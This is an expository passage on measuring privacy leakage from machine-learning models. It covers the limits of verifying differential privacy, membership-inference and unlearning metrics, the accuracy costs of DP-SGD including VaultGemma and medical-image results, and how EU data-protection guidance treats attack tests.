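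A tester needs fewer runs if the developer describes the method's output probabilities in advance, even if the tester doesn't trust the description. In Gilbert and McMillan's tests, the number of runs falls from n/α² to √n/α², ignoring constant factors. For a single 32-bit weight and α = 0.00001, it falls from about 4 × 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10¹⁴. They found only one kind of guarantee that a tester can check efficiently without such a description. This guarantee may fail on a small share of outputs and a small share of datasets, and neither share can be extremely small.

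They also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If r runs per dataset are enough to check a guarantee, then for any method that misses the guarantee by more than the margin, r runs are also enough to tell which of two neighbouring datasets the method is using. A strong guarantee is supposed to make the datasets hard to tell apart even after many runs, so a guarantee that can be verified quickly from outputs can't be strong.

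These results apply to arbitrary methods from developers the tester doesn't trust. Assumptions, such as the Gaussian trade-off curve in many audits, can make testing much more efficient, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the accuracy of the assumption.

### Reading the program

Checking whether a program is differentially private is hard even for a tester who can read its code. In *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private*, Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser (2019) studied programs that can flip coins but have no loops. Showing that such a program violates pure DP at a given ε requires finding two neighbouring datasets and an output that is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other, while showing that it satisfies the guarantee requires ruling out every such combination.

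Checking even one combination of datasets and output means counting the sequences of coin flips that lead to the output, and a program with 1,000 coin flips has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser proved that deciding the question is complete for coNP^#P, a complexity class that contains NP and combines the search over datasets and outputs with the counting. No efficient method exists even for estimating ε or δ to within a chosen error unless P = NP.

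According to *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023), checking whether a program is differentially private is much harder if the program has loops, but the problem is still decidable if all the program's data are finite. For programs that mix finite and infinite data, no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

The exception is a program made of private steps whose ε and δ values are already known. Jack Murtagh and Salil Vadhan showed that exactly computing the tightest overall privacy guarantee for such a program is hard, but that an efficient algorithm can approximate it to any desired accuracy. The privacy proof for DP-SGD also combines known guarantees for individual steps.

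### Learning the best attack from samples

A classifier can also learn the attack from examples. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any attacker can achieve when guessing a secret from a system's output. If the secret is membership and both answers are equally likely, the Bayes risk in the earlier four-output example is 30%. The maximum advantage is then 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, as before.

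The simplest way to estimate the Bayes risk is to count how often each output occurs with each secret. Counting fails for outputs that have not occurred before, and almost every output of a neural network is new. Cherubin and colleagues therefore use nearest-neighbour classifiers, which guess that an output has the same secret as the most similar outputs seen so far. Some of these classifiers are universally consistent, which means that their error approaches the Bayes risk for every possible system as the number of samples grows.

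Nobody can say in advance how many samples are enough. Under David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, if all possible systems are equally likely, every classifier, including one that guesses at random, does equally well on outputs it has not seen. So for any two classifiers, each learns faster than the other on some systems. The table gives the number of samples that three estimators needed on artificial systems with a known Bayes risk and up to 10,000 possible outputs.

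| System | Counting | Nearest neighbour | Several nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric noise, ν = 0.1 | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| Geometric noise, ν = 0.02 | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| Contrived so that similar outputs mislead | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

Each estimator was the fastest on one of the three systems. Cherubin and colleagues recommend running several and keeping the one that converges fastest. That is sensible, but on a real system the evaluator doesn't know the true value and can't tell whether an estimate has converged or stalled. After any finite number of samples, the classifier is one more attack, so its success is a lower bound on the supremum over all attacks.

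### The best convex region

Wu and colleagues avoid retraining by limiting the family of attacks. They consider attacks on a classifier that see only the model's confidence values and the record's label. Each such attack amounts to a region in the space of possible confidence values and labels, and it flags the records that land in the region. For a family of regions, they define the discrepancy as

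the largest value, over all regions R in the family, of |share of training records in R − share of the population in R|.

No attack whose region is in the family can have a larger advantage on that model. The choice of family matters because if it contained every region, some region would separate the training records from all others, and the discrepancy would be 1 for every model, much as with the attack that is just a list of the training records. Wu and colleagues chose the convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Since each record has exactly one label, this amounts to choosing one convex region of confidence values for each class.

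They proved that the discrepancy over convex regions is at least as large as the advantage of any attack that thresholds one of four popular scores: the loss, the model's highest confidence value, the entropy of its confidence values (how spread out they are), and a modified entropy that takes the label into account. A loss threshold, for example, flags records for which the confidence in the correct class is above some value, which is a convex region for each class. An entropy threshold flags concentrated predictions. That region isn't convex, but its complement is, and the two have the same discrepancy because the definition takes an absolute value.

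Finding the best convex region is very hard. Wu and colleagues replace general convex regions with polytopes, regions with flat sides. They proved that about 4 × 10⁶¹ sides are enough for an exact answer with 10,000 training records and ten classes. Finding the best polytope is NP-hard even with two sides.

They therefore approximate it with a metric called CPM (Convex Polytope Machine). They use a polytope with 1,000 sides, replace the count of correctly classified records with a smooth loss function, and adjust each side's position by gradient descent. The computation took at most 20 minutes per model on one Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics card.

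Gradient descent may not find the best polytope, and CPM is the advantage of the one it does find. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, CPM is the success of one particular attack. It is therefore a lower bound on the discrepancy, and the theorem about the four scores does not apply to it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the plain loss threshold scored slightly higher than CPM, which could not happen if CPM had reached the true maximum.

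### What CPM found

Wu and colleagues compared CPM with the four scores on two image datasets and two tables of records. They trained models in the ordinary way, with Mixup (which trains on blends of pairs of examples), or with RelaxLoss (one of the defences that Aerni and colleagues later tested). CPM was very close to the loss threshold for the ordinary models but clearly above it for the other two kinds. For public ImageNet classifiers, the gap was also small for the older models and much larger for newer versions that used many techniques to improve accuracy on new images.

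The researchers infer that the popular scores were designed around standard models and that newer training methods need different scores. They tested this with one score that imitates Mixup and one that imitates RelaxLoss. Each had the highest advantage on models trained with the method it imitates, but the gains were small. The largest was on CIFAR-100, where the RelaxLoss score raised the advantage from 6.6% to 8.6%. In the other seven comparisons, the gain was below 0.6 percentage points.

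Some of CPM's lead may come from its evaluation, which fitted the polytope to all the training records and half of the test records, then scored it on the same training records and the other half of the test records. On CIFAR-100, the polytope has about 200,000 parameters and was fitted to only 10,000 training records, so it could gain by overfitting to them. The small gap for ordinary models suggests that this effect was minor there, but the larger gaps are harder to interpret. Holding back some of the training records from the fitting would settle the matter.

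The exact discrepancy has a related weakness. With many classes, it could be close to 1 even for a model that leaks nothing. The smallest convex region around the confidence values of all training records in one class contains every one of those records, so the discrepancy is high whenever most new records of that class fall outside it. The CIFAR-100 models had 100 training records per class, each with 100 confidence values. A hundred points enclose almost none of such a space, so nearly every new record would fall outside the region even if the model had never seen the training data.

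Attacks that use reference models, such as LiRA, are outside the family because they apply a different threshold to each record, so a low CPM would not limit LiRA's success. Wu and colleagues left these attacks out because of the computation they require, noting that training the largest Llama 2 language model took about 1.7 million GPU hours. Attacks that read the weights or query the model on altered copies of a record are also outside the family. CPM also averages over all training records, so it can hide the most exposed ones.

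### A worst-case score for deleted records

The supremum has also entered the definition of a metric for machine unlearning, which means updating a model so that it forgets certain training records. Privacy laws can require companies to erase a person's data on request, and retraining without the data is usually too expensive. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, measure how well a model has forgotten with a game:

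1. Split a dataset at random into records to retain, records to forget and test records, with as many test records as records to forget.
2. Train a model on the first two groups, then apply the unlearning method to the records it should forget.
3. Flip a coin to choose either the forgotten records or the test records.
4. Let the attacker inspect the updated model and draw records from the chosen group. The attacker then guesses which group it is.

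The advantage is the attacker's TPR minus FPR, averaged over every possible split (as an absolute value). Unlearning quality is then

quality = 1 − sup over all efficient attackers A of Adv(A).

The definition improves on the common practice of reporting only an attack's success. Retraining from scratch is the ideal way to forget, and it scores exactly 1 under this definition. Suppose that Dan's record is to be forgotten and Eve's is a test record. Retraining uses neither record. Another split reverses their roles, and retraining gives the same distribution of models. An attack that tends to flag Dan's record is therefore right in one split and wrong in the other, so its bias cancels out.

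A raw attack score lacks this property. Tu, Hu and Ma computed 1 minus the AUC of an attack for models trained with DP at ε = 50, so that higher means better forgetting. SalUn, an approximate unlearning method, scored 0.488, which is higher than the 0.479 for full retraining, the ideal.

Averaging over every split is infeasible, so the SWAP test uses only two, identical except that the forgotten records and the test records are swapped. This keeps the symmetry, and retraining still scores 1. Two unrelated splits would not work. If Dan is forgotten and Eve tested in one split, and Finn is forgotten and Gus tested in the other, an attack that always flags Dan and Finn has an advantage of 1 without using the model.

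The definition also comes with a theorem about certified removal, a guarantee like DP that the updated model has nearly the same distribution as a retrained one. If it holds with parameters ε and δ, the quality is at least

(4 − 4δ) / (e^ε + 1) − 1.

With a tiny δ, the bound is 0.90 at ε = 0.1 and 0.08 at ε = 1. Above an ε of about 1.1 it is negative and guarantees nothing. Tu, Hu and Ma ran experiments to check the theorem at ε = 50, 150 and 600. These confirmed that measured quality falls as ε rises, but the ε values were too large to test the bound.

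### How the supremum dropped out in practice

Tu, Hu and Ma state that the supremum cannot be computed exactly because it ranges over every efficient attack algorithm. One of their two simplifications is to let the attacker draw only one record from the chosen group, since the attacks they knew of judge each record separately. An attacker who combined weak evidence from many records might do much better.

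The other simplification replaces the supremum with known attacks. Tu, Hu and Ma argue that the result approximates the supremum if the attacks search a large enough space, because attack designers already try to maximise the advantage. They add that an evaluator can improve the estimate by taking the best of several attacks. Their experiments used the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues and three simple rules from Song and Mittal, but not LiRA. The practical score is therefore 1 minus the result of a small suite of old attacks.

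The table shows some of their scores for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data to forget.

| Method | Ordinary training | Training with DP, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.888 | 0.996 |
| Reversed training on the forgotten records | 0.628 | 0.980 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.576 | 0.972 |
| No unlearning at all | 0.587 | 0.972 |

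Doing nothing scored 0.587 with ordinary training. Part of that score may be deserved, because many records leave little trace, but Tu and colleagues attribute part of it to weak attacks and say the metric will improve as attacks do. With DP at ε = 50, doing nothing scored 0.972, although the theorem gives no guarantee at that ε.

The practical version keeps the benefit of the symmetrical game, so retraining remains a fixed reference point. As with any attack suite, only a low score is sound evidence, because it shows a failure. The ranking is also uncertain, since a new attack might expose the dampening method much more than the other methods, as adapted attacks did with several privacy defences.

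### Restricting the family, searching for attacks, or proving a bound

Restricting the family of attacks gives a real upper limit when the family is small enough to check completely. An evaluator with 10,000 training records and 10,000 others can try every threshold on the loss, because at most about 20,000 thresholds give different results. The highest advantage found is the exact maximum for those records over all attacks that use only a loss threshold. As the family grows to cover more realistic attackers, the exact maximum gets harder to find, and CPM no longer guarantees a limit even for the family it approximates.

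An evaluator can instead search a wide space of attacks without trying to cover all of it. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) uses language-model agents for this search. One agent proposes new ways to compute a membership score, and another refines the best ones so far. Other agents write the code, run it and record what worked. The researchers limited each search to 100 designs and about two hours, then tested the best design on separate data.

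The agents attacked a language model with 1.4 billion parameters (Pythia) using only the text it generated. The AUC on ArXiv papers rose from 0.547 for the best human-designed attack to 0.730, so the human-designed attack was evidently far from the best possible one for that data. The AUC also rose from 0.664 to 0.750 on GitHub code and from 0.689 to 0.729 on PubMed articles. An attack found on ArXiv papers worked well on some other kinds of text but not on GitHub code.

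Some of the score may not be leakage. In the group's tests on image-and-text models, a classifier that saw only the images and never queried the model had an AUC of 0.796 on one dataset and 0.944 on another. Both AUCs are higher than the best attack's, so the members and non-members were visibly different. The text results may have a milder form of this problem, since Wang and colleagues found that six published attacks did no better than chance on clean data for Pythia models of similar size.

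Tran and colleagues say they aim to estimate the worst-case leakage, but their search guarantees only a lower bound. It covered one step of the attack, the computation of a score from fixed model outputs, and 15% to 20% of the proposed designs never ran successfully. The result also depends on the model that runs the search. Replacing the open model Qwen-3-80B with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a stronger attack in the one setting they compared. Both are well behind the best models available in late 2026, so repeating the search today would probably find a stronger attack. Automated search is therefore useful for keeping an attack suite up to date, but it is poorly suited to certifying a model that will stay public for years.

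Only a proof can bound the success of attacks that nobody has tried. The hardness results concern arbitrary programs, so a designer can avoid them by choosing a program that is easy to analyse, such as DP-SGD. The bound holds only for the procedure and threat model in the proof, and it may be far above the true worst case.

For some kinds of data, a formula gives the exact worst case with no search. Aubinais and colleagues consider records that can take only a limited number of values, where value k has probability pₖ. If the training method depends only on how often each value occurs in the n training records, and members and non-members are equally likely, then the largest advantage possible for any attack on any such method is

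½ × the sum over k of the expected size of |share of training records with value k − pₖ|.

For one yes-or-no answer with equal probabilities, this is about 0.4/√n, or 0.004 with 10,000 records. Even if an organisation published the exact counts, the best attack on the average member would be almost useless.

A table with 30 yes-or-no columns has about a billion possible rows. If all rows are equally likely, 10,000 records will almost all be different, and the formula gives an advantage of more than 0.9999. This is the advantage for the worst possible training method, one whose output reveals the whole table. Most methods leak less, but the formula can't show that for any particular method. For data this varied, a useful limit on all attacks has to be based on the training method.

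## Measurements of what a guarantee over all attacks costs

DP-SGD is the training method developers most often use to limit how well any attack can work. It lowers accuracy, requires more computation and causes language models to fail to learn some facts. Critics argue that much of this harm comes from protecting against attackers who don't exist.

### How clipping and noise produce the bound

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, describe the standard form of the method. Each training step goes as follows:

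1. Draw a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance q of being in it.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch. The gradient lists how the loss on that record would change if each weight changed slightly.
3. Clip the gradients by shortening any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the total, and divide by the expected batch size.
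5. Use this noisy average to adjust the weights.

Clipping makes the bound possible because it stops any record, including one nobody has thought of, from shifting the total by more than C. Without clipping, a single record could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. An attacker who sees the noisy total and knows every other record must tell apart two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. This is the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ.

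Random batches strengthen the guarantee because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the target record. If each record has probability q of being in a batch, a step that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records in its batch is (log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ)-differentially private for the whole dataset. When q is 1%, an ε of 1 shrinks to about 0.017. A program called a privacy accountant then combines the privacy losses from all the steps into a total ε.

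Clipping and noise both lower accuracy. Suppose nine records in a batch have a gradient of 1 for some weight and one unusual record has a gradient of −12. The true average is −0.3. With a clipping limit of 1, the average becomes 0.8, so the weight moves in the wrong direction and the unusual record has little effect.

The harm from noise depends on the size of the model and the batch. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, used σ = 0.614 and an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences. The noise in the averaged gradient is then about 0.04C long, while the average without noise can be at most C long. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19C long and would prevent the model from learning anything. Private training therefore needs very large batches, which require a lot of data and computation.

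### Accuracy on image benchmarks

The CIFAR-10 accuracy figures that researchers usually quote are out of date. Modi and colleagues summarise results up to 2022 as 60% accuracy at ε near 1 and just over 80% at ε near 8, compared with more than 99% without privacy. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) raised the best accuracy at ε = 1 from 60.6% to 72.3%. Its method first trains the network on synthetic images that contain no real data. Mokhtari and colleagues still counted it as the state of the art without public data.

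Newer work hasn't clearly improved on these results under the same conditions. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) trains only some of the weights, which reduces the total noise. It reports 64.4% at ε = 1 and 72.8% at ε = 8, but these figures are only loosely comparable with earlier work because the network designs differ.

Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report much higher accuracy, with 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4, but with less protection. Their guarantee covers the images and treats the labels as public, so it would not hide a diagnosis used as a label. They also add the randomness to the network's output, but compute the weight updates from both that output and the raw image. The released weights therefore have the stated protection only if the proof covers this use of the raw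 image.

Public data makes the largest difference. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned privately on CIFAR-10 reaches 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports a new best result for private methods on CIFAR-10, using a small network trained on synthetic embeddings (numerical summaries of images) generated with DP.

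| Setting on CIFAR-10 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No public data, results up to 2022 | about 60% | just over 80% |
| No public data, 2023 | 72.3% | – |
| No public data, restricted training, 2026 | 64.4% | 72.8% |
| Public pre-training | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| No privacy | more than 99% | more than 99% |

These results are weak evidence about the data that most needs protection, because CIFAR-10 and the public collections used for pre-training contain photographs of everyday objects. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore tested private training on two medical datasets: CheXpert, with 224,316 chest X-rays, and EyePACS, whose training set has 35,126 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They used AUC to measure how well the models diagnosed patients.

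| EyePACS model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on hand-designed features, no public data | 0.637 | 0.664 | 0.674 | 0.693 |
| Network pre-trained on ImageNet, all layers fine-tuned | 0.693 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.836 |

In the second row, training with DP lowers the result by 0.028 at ε = 8 and by 0.143 at ε = 1. But a clinic that didn't need DP would use neither of these networks. The best published non-private result on EyePACS is 0.951, which is 0.143 above the best private result at ε = 8. Part of that gap comes from the choice of network and training recipe, since the same network reached only 0.836 without privacy, but a clinic choosing between the best available private and non-private models would still face the whole gap.

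Techniques that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 also didn't reliably help on medical images. In 2022, De and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7% by combining larger batches, several distorted copies of each image and other techniques. When Mokhtari and colleagues tried the same sequence of techniques on the medical data, increasing the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but did not help on EyePACS, which has about a sixth as many images. Distorted copies generally helped on CheXpert and hurt on EyePACS. Hospitals with small, specialised datasets are therefore likely to lose the most accuracy when they train with a guarantee.

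### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was then the largest open language model trained with DP from the start, and its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This limits the TPR of any attack on one protected unit to 0.74% at an FPR of 0.1%.

The guarantee protects single sequences of 1,024 tokens, which may hold only part of a long document or of one person's data. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. If information about someone appears in three sequences, DP's rule for groups gives an ε of up to 6, and the same cap rises to about 40%. At seven copies, the stated ε and δ give no useful limit. These are upper limits, and the actual leakage may be far lower.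 Google also reused a tokenizer it had built without DP, so the guarantee does not cover the text used to build the tokenizer.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the unit in terms of facts in the announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can learn it. This rule is sensible for general knowledge, but it gives weak protection to someone whose leaked address appears on forty websites.

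The table shows the percentage of correct answers for VaultGemma, Gemma 3 1B (an ordinary Google model of the same size), and a larger version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
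| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs comparably to non-private models from about five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of differential privacy, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe. Still, the non-private Gemma 3 answers three and a half times as many general-knowledge questions correctly.

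VaultGemma also took a lot of computation for its size. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 530 million tokens per step. Google had run many smaller experiments to find the best use of a fixed budget, and Sinha and McKenna report that a developer using DP should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. They also found that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the computation or the data grows too.

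Google then tested whether the model had memorised its training text. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether the model produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation, while every non-private Gemma model showed some. The test used only one kind of attack, but the proved bound covers all others for each sequence.

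As of December 2026, no one appears to have released a larger open model trained with DP from the start. Google's later publications concern private fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has used its DP software internally to fine-tune models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) sets out a narrower threat model for such work, aimed at protecting the fine-tuning dataset from extraction attacks. Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private training from scratch, but it leaves the pre-training data unprotected. The VaultGemma report warns that calling a model "private" when only its fine-tuning used DP can create a false sense of security.

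### Factual errors in private language models

Standard measures of language quality can miss some of the harm that a privacy guarantee does to a model's output. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-weight model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles from their titles. Another language model split the output into separate claims and checked each one against the original article. The table gives the average share of claims that the original supported.

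| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, fine-tuning at ε = 8 removed all the benefit of the new data. The difference between ε = 16 and non-private training on these articles was not statistically significant, but the other differences from non-private training were.

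Five graduate students also checked claims from 30 pairs of AI-generated articles. Where the automatic scores were high, the students found support in the source for 54% of the claims from the non-private model and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. The private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one, meaning they predicted the text better, but they made more factual errors. A developer who tracks only perplexity would therefore underestimate how much private training degrades the model.

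Some of this loss is intended, since a private model should not learn a fact that occurs in one record. But the models made up facts to replace the ones they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it, and that under stricter guarantees even the highest frequencies they tested were not enough. DP fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew.

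### Why models with a large ε resist known attacks

Developers often limit these drawbacks by accepting a larger ε, but a large ε guarantees little. Under pure DP at ε = 7, an attacker could be right 99.9% of the time. Yet Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that companies often deploy systems with an ε of 7 or more, and that models with an ε of 8 or more have resisted the strongest known attacks. Aerni and colleagues' DP-SGD baseline, with a proved ε above 3,000, is an extreme example.

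The full trade-off curve explains part of the puzzle. For a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8, it limits an attack's TPR to 8% at an FPR of 0.1%. Lowy and colleagues offer the further explanation that DP assumes an attacker who knows every record except the target, and real attackers rarely know that much.

Suppose a clinic publishes the number of women among its patients, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 0.6. For this release μ is 1.67, which corresponds to ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001. An attacker wants to know whether Ann is a patient. An attacker who knows all the other patients can subtract the other women from the count, leaving 0 or 1 plus the noise, and their advantage can reach 0.60. If the attacker knows only that there are 1,000 other patients, each with an even chance of being a woman, the number of other women has a standard deviation of about 16. This uncertainty hides Ann far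 better than the noise does, and the highest possible advantage falls to about 0.025.

Lowy and colleagues turn this idea into a definition called practical membership privacy. The attacker knows a pool of records, such as all customers of a health insurer, and that a random half of them are in the training data. For every record in the pool, the output must be nearly as likely with the record as without it, averaged over all possible choices of the other records. The parameter ε̃ limits the difference as ε does in DP. The attacker can still have unlimited computing power and use any attack, so ε̃ also bounds all attacks, but under a weaker threat model.

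They calculated ε̃ for two simple private methods. One was the exponential mechanism, which chooses one option from a list and favours those with a low loss. In a simulation with two extreme outliers in the pool, an ε of 10 corresponded to an ε̃ of 0.123, which limits any such attacker to 53% accuracy. In another simulation, an ε of about 28.5 corresponded to an ε̃ of 2.14, which permits 89% accuracy. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the data.

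The simulations are small. The exponential mechanism simulations use six training records, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of records. For the Gaussian mechanism, Lowy and colleagues estimated the average of 100 records and set δ to 0.01, which would allow a method that, on average, publishes one of the 100 records outright. None of the calculations covers a neural network trained with DP-SGD, so they make the explanation plausible for such networks but don't prove it.

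The protection can also disappear after another release. Suppose the clinic had published a separate noisy count just before Ann might have joined, and nobody else joined or left between the two counts. Subtracting one count from the other removes the attacker's uncertainty about the other patients, and the highest possible advantage rises from 0.025 to 0.44. The DP limit of 0.60 still holds. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't add up across releases as DP does, and they don't recommend it as a substitute for DP.

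### The argument that even attack scores overstate the threat

Jebreel and colleagues go further and argue that attack suites, which can miss leaks, already exaggerate the danger. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and checked four conditions for a realistic threat:

- **The model is not overfitted.** Its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new data. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 10 passed.
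- **The model is competitive.** Its accuracy is within 5% of the best published result. Of 50 combinations, 12 passed.
- **The attack is reliable.** It meets their 95% standard when one candidate in ten is a member. Of 61 combinations, 16 passed.
- **The attack is affordable.** Eight of the 13 attacks had a high computational cost, usually because they required two or more extra models.

No attack met all four conditions. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost to DP is disproportionate, noting that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, particularly for rare diseases. They prefer measures aimed at specific disclosures, such as training on a sample of the population or ensuring that people with similar records have different values for the confidential attribute.

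The EyePACS results show that their concern about accuracy is well founded. But the first two conditions describe the models that researchers chose to attack, so failing them doesn't show that the attack would fail on a better model. The re-test of LiRA on well-trained classifiers is stronger evidence for their view, because it directly measured the drop in the attack's success. The compute condition suits large models better than small ones, since a clinical classifier may train in minutes, which makes it practical to train reference models.

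The competitiveness condition also weakens the case against DP when suitable public data exist. For CIFAR-10, it requires an accuracy of about 94.5%, and the network with public pre-training reached 94.7% at ε = 1, so a private model can be good enough to deploy by this standard. The objection still applies where such data don't exist, as for many medical images.

An attack score can overstate today's threat, when the test assumes an attacker with data and computation that few real attackers have, and still understate the worst case. Jebreel and colleagues have good evidence about the overstatement, but their review of existing attacks can't settle whether the scores understate the worst case.

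### Whether resistance at large ε is more than an attack-suite result

Advocates of bounds over all attacks can reply to the large-ε argument that a proved ε of 3,000 rules out almost nothing, and that the evidence of safety comes from an attack suite. This reply is weaker at ε = 8, where the full trade-off curve gives a meaningful limit on leakage at a low false positive rate. But that limit may still be many times higher than the leakage that known attacks find, and only the attacks support the lower figure.

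Modi and colleagues point out that a developer can sometimes enforce a weaker threat model by computing all the gradients in-house and publishing only the final model. This may lower the worst-case leakage over all attacks, but the restriction alone doesn't establish by how much. Audits found much less leakage when the attacker saw only the final model, then found much more when auditors chose starting weights that were worse for privacy. Without a proof for the restricted attacker, the lower figure covers only the attacks that were tried.

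Some restrictions on attackers are also hard to enforce. A company can limit outsiders to queries while it hosts a model, but not after it releases the weights, as Google did with VaultGemma. Nobody can ensure that an attacker doesn't know the other records, because the attacker may already have a leaked copy of the database or be a staff member who knows most of the patients.

The reply fails where someone has proved a bound for the weaker attacker and the developer can enforce the conditions. The bound then covers every attack in the restricted threat model, including future ones, and justifies a smaller ε. Modi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which hiding the intermediate models greatly improves the provable guarantee in some settings. *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* (2024) presents a training method designed around such a proof,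 which requires training 40 auxiliary models in its image experiments. For an ordinary deep network trained with DP-SGD, no general proof gives a small ε of this kind. If a hospital releases such a network at ε = 8, it can rely on the trade-off curve for the worst case, but current attacks can only give it an estimate of the risk today.

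## How official guidance treats a passed attack test

A hospital in the European Union that wants to release a model also needs to know whether the law counts the model as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data, so anyone may copy and use an anonymous model without the duties that come with patient records. If someone can identify patients from the model, those duties apply to it. Regulators therefore have to decide how much a passed attack test proves.

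### Means "reasonably likely" to be used

Under the GDPR's preamble, whether data is anonymous depends on the means that the holder of the data, or anyone else, is "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explain how the EU's highest court has interpreted this standard. A means may not count as reasonably likely to be used if identification would be impossible, would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, or is prohibited by law. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero.

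This standard requires less than resistance to every possible attack. The supremum over attacks includes attackers with unlimited computing power who, under DP's threat model, also know every record except the target. Under the GDPR, the attacker has to pay for computing power and find the extra data. If an attack needs 100 times as many reference records as the training set contains, as in the cases Haghifam and colleagues studied, and nobody could reasonably collect them, it would probably not count in law, although the supremum would still include it.

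The EDPB warns developers against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, and its list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. A business partner who lacks the skill to run an attack but could easily hire someone who has it counts as able to run it. A legal ban on the attack doesn't help the developer if there is concrete evidence that people are likely to ignore the ban.

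The EDPB also says that most documented attack techniques need limited resources and run on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to reduce the resources needed even further. A regulator who follows the draft is therefore unlikely to accept Jebreel and colleagues' argument about the resources attacks require, at least for a small clinical classifier.

### The 2024 opinion on AI models

The board had already addressed trained models in Opinion 28/2024, after a national regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB (2024) answered that it is not always, because a model's weights can retain information about people even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. Regulators must judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting a person's data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through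 queries are both insignificant for everyone in the training data.

The opinion asks regulators to look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests. It lists membership inference, reconstruction of training data and several others among the attacks to test for. It treats a model's resistance to the leading published attacks as evidence about those attacks only. This parallels the technical point that a suite score is a lower bound on leakage.

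The amount of testing a regulator expects can depend on who has access to the model. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that unknown people can attack with unknown methods. The EDPB also wants the assessment to consider direct access to the model, so a developer can't rely on query-based tests alone.

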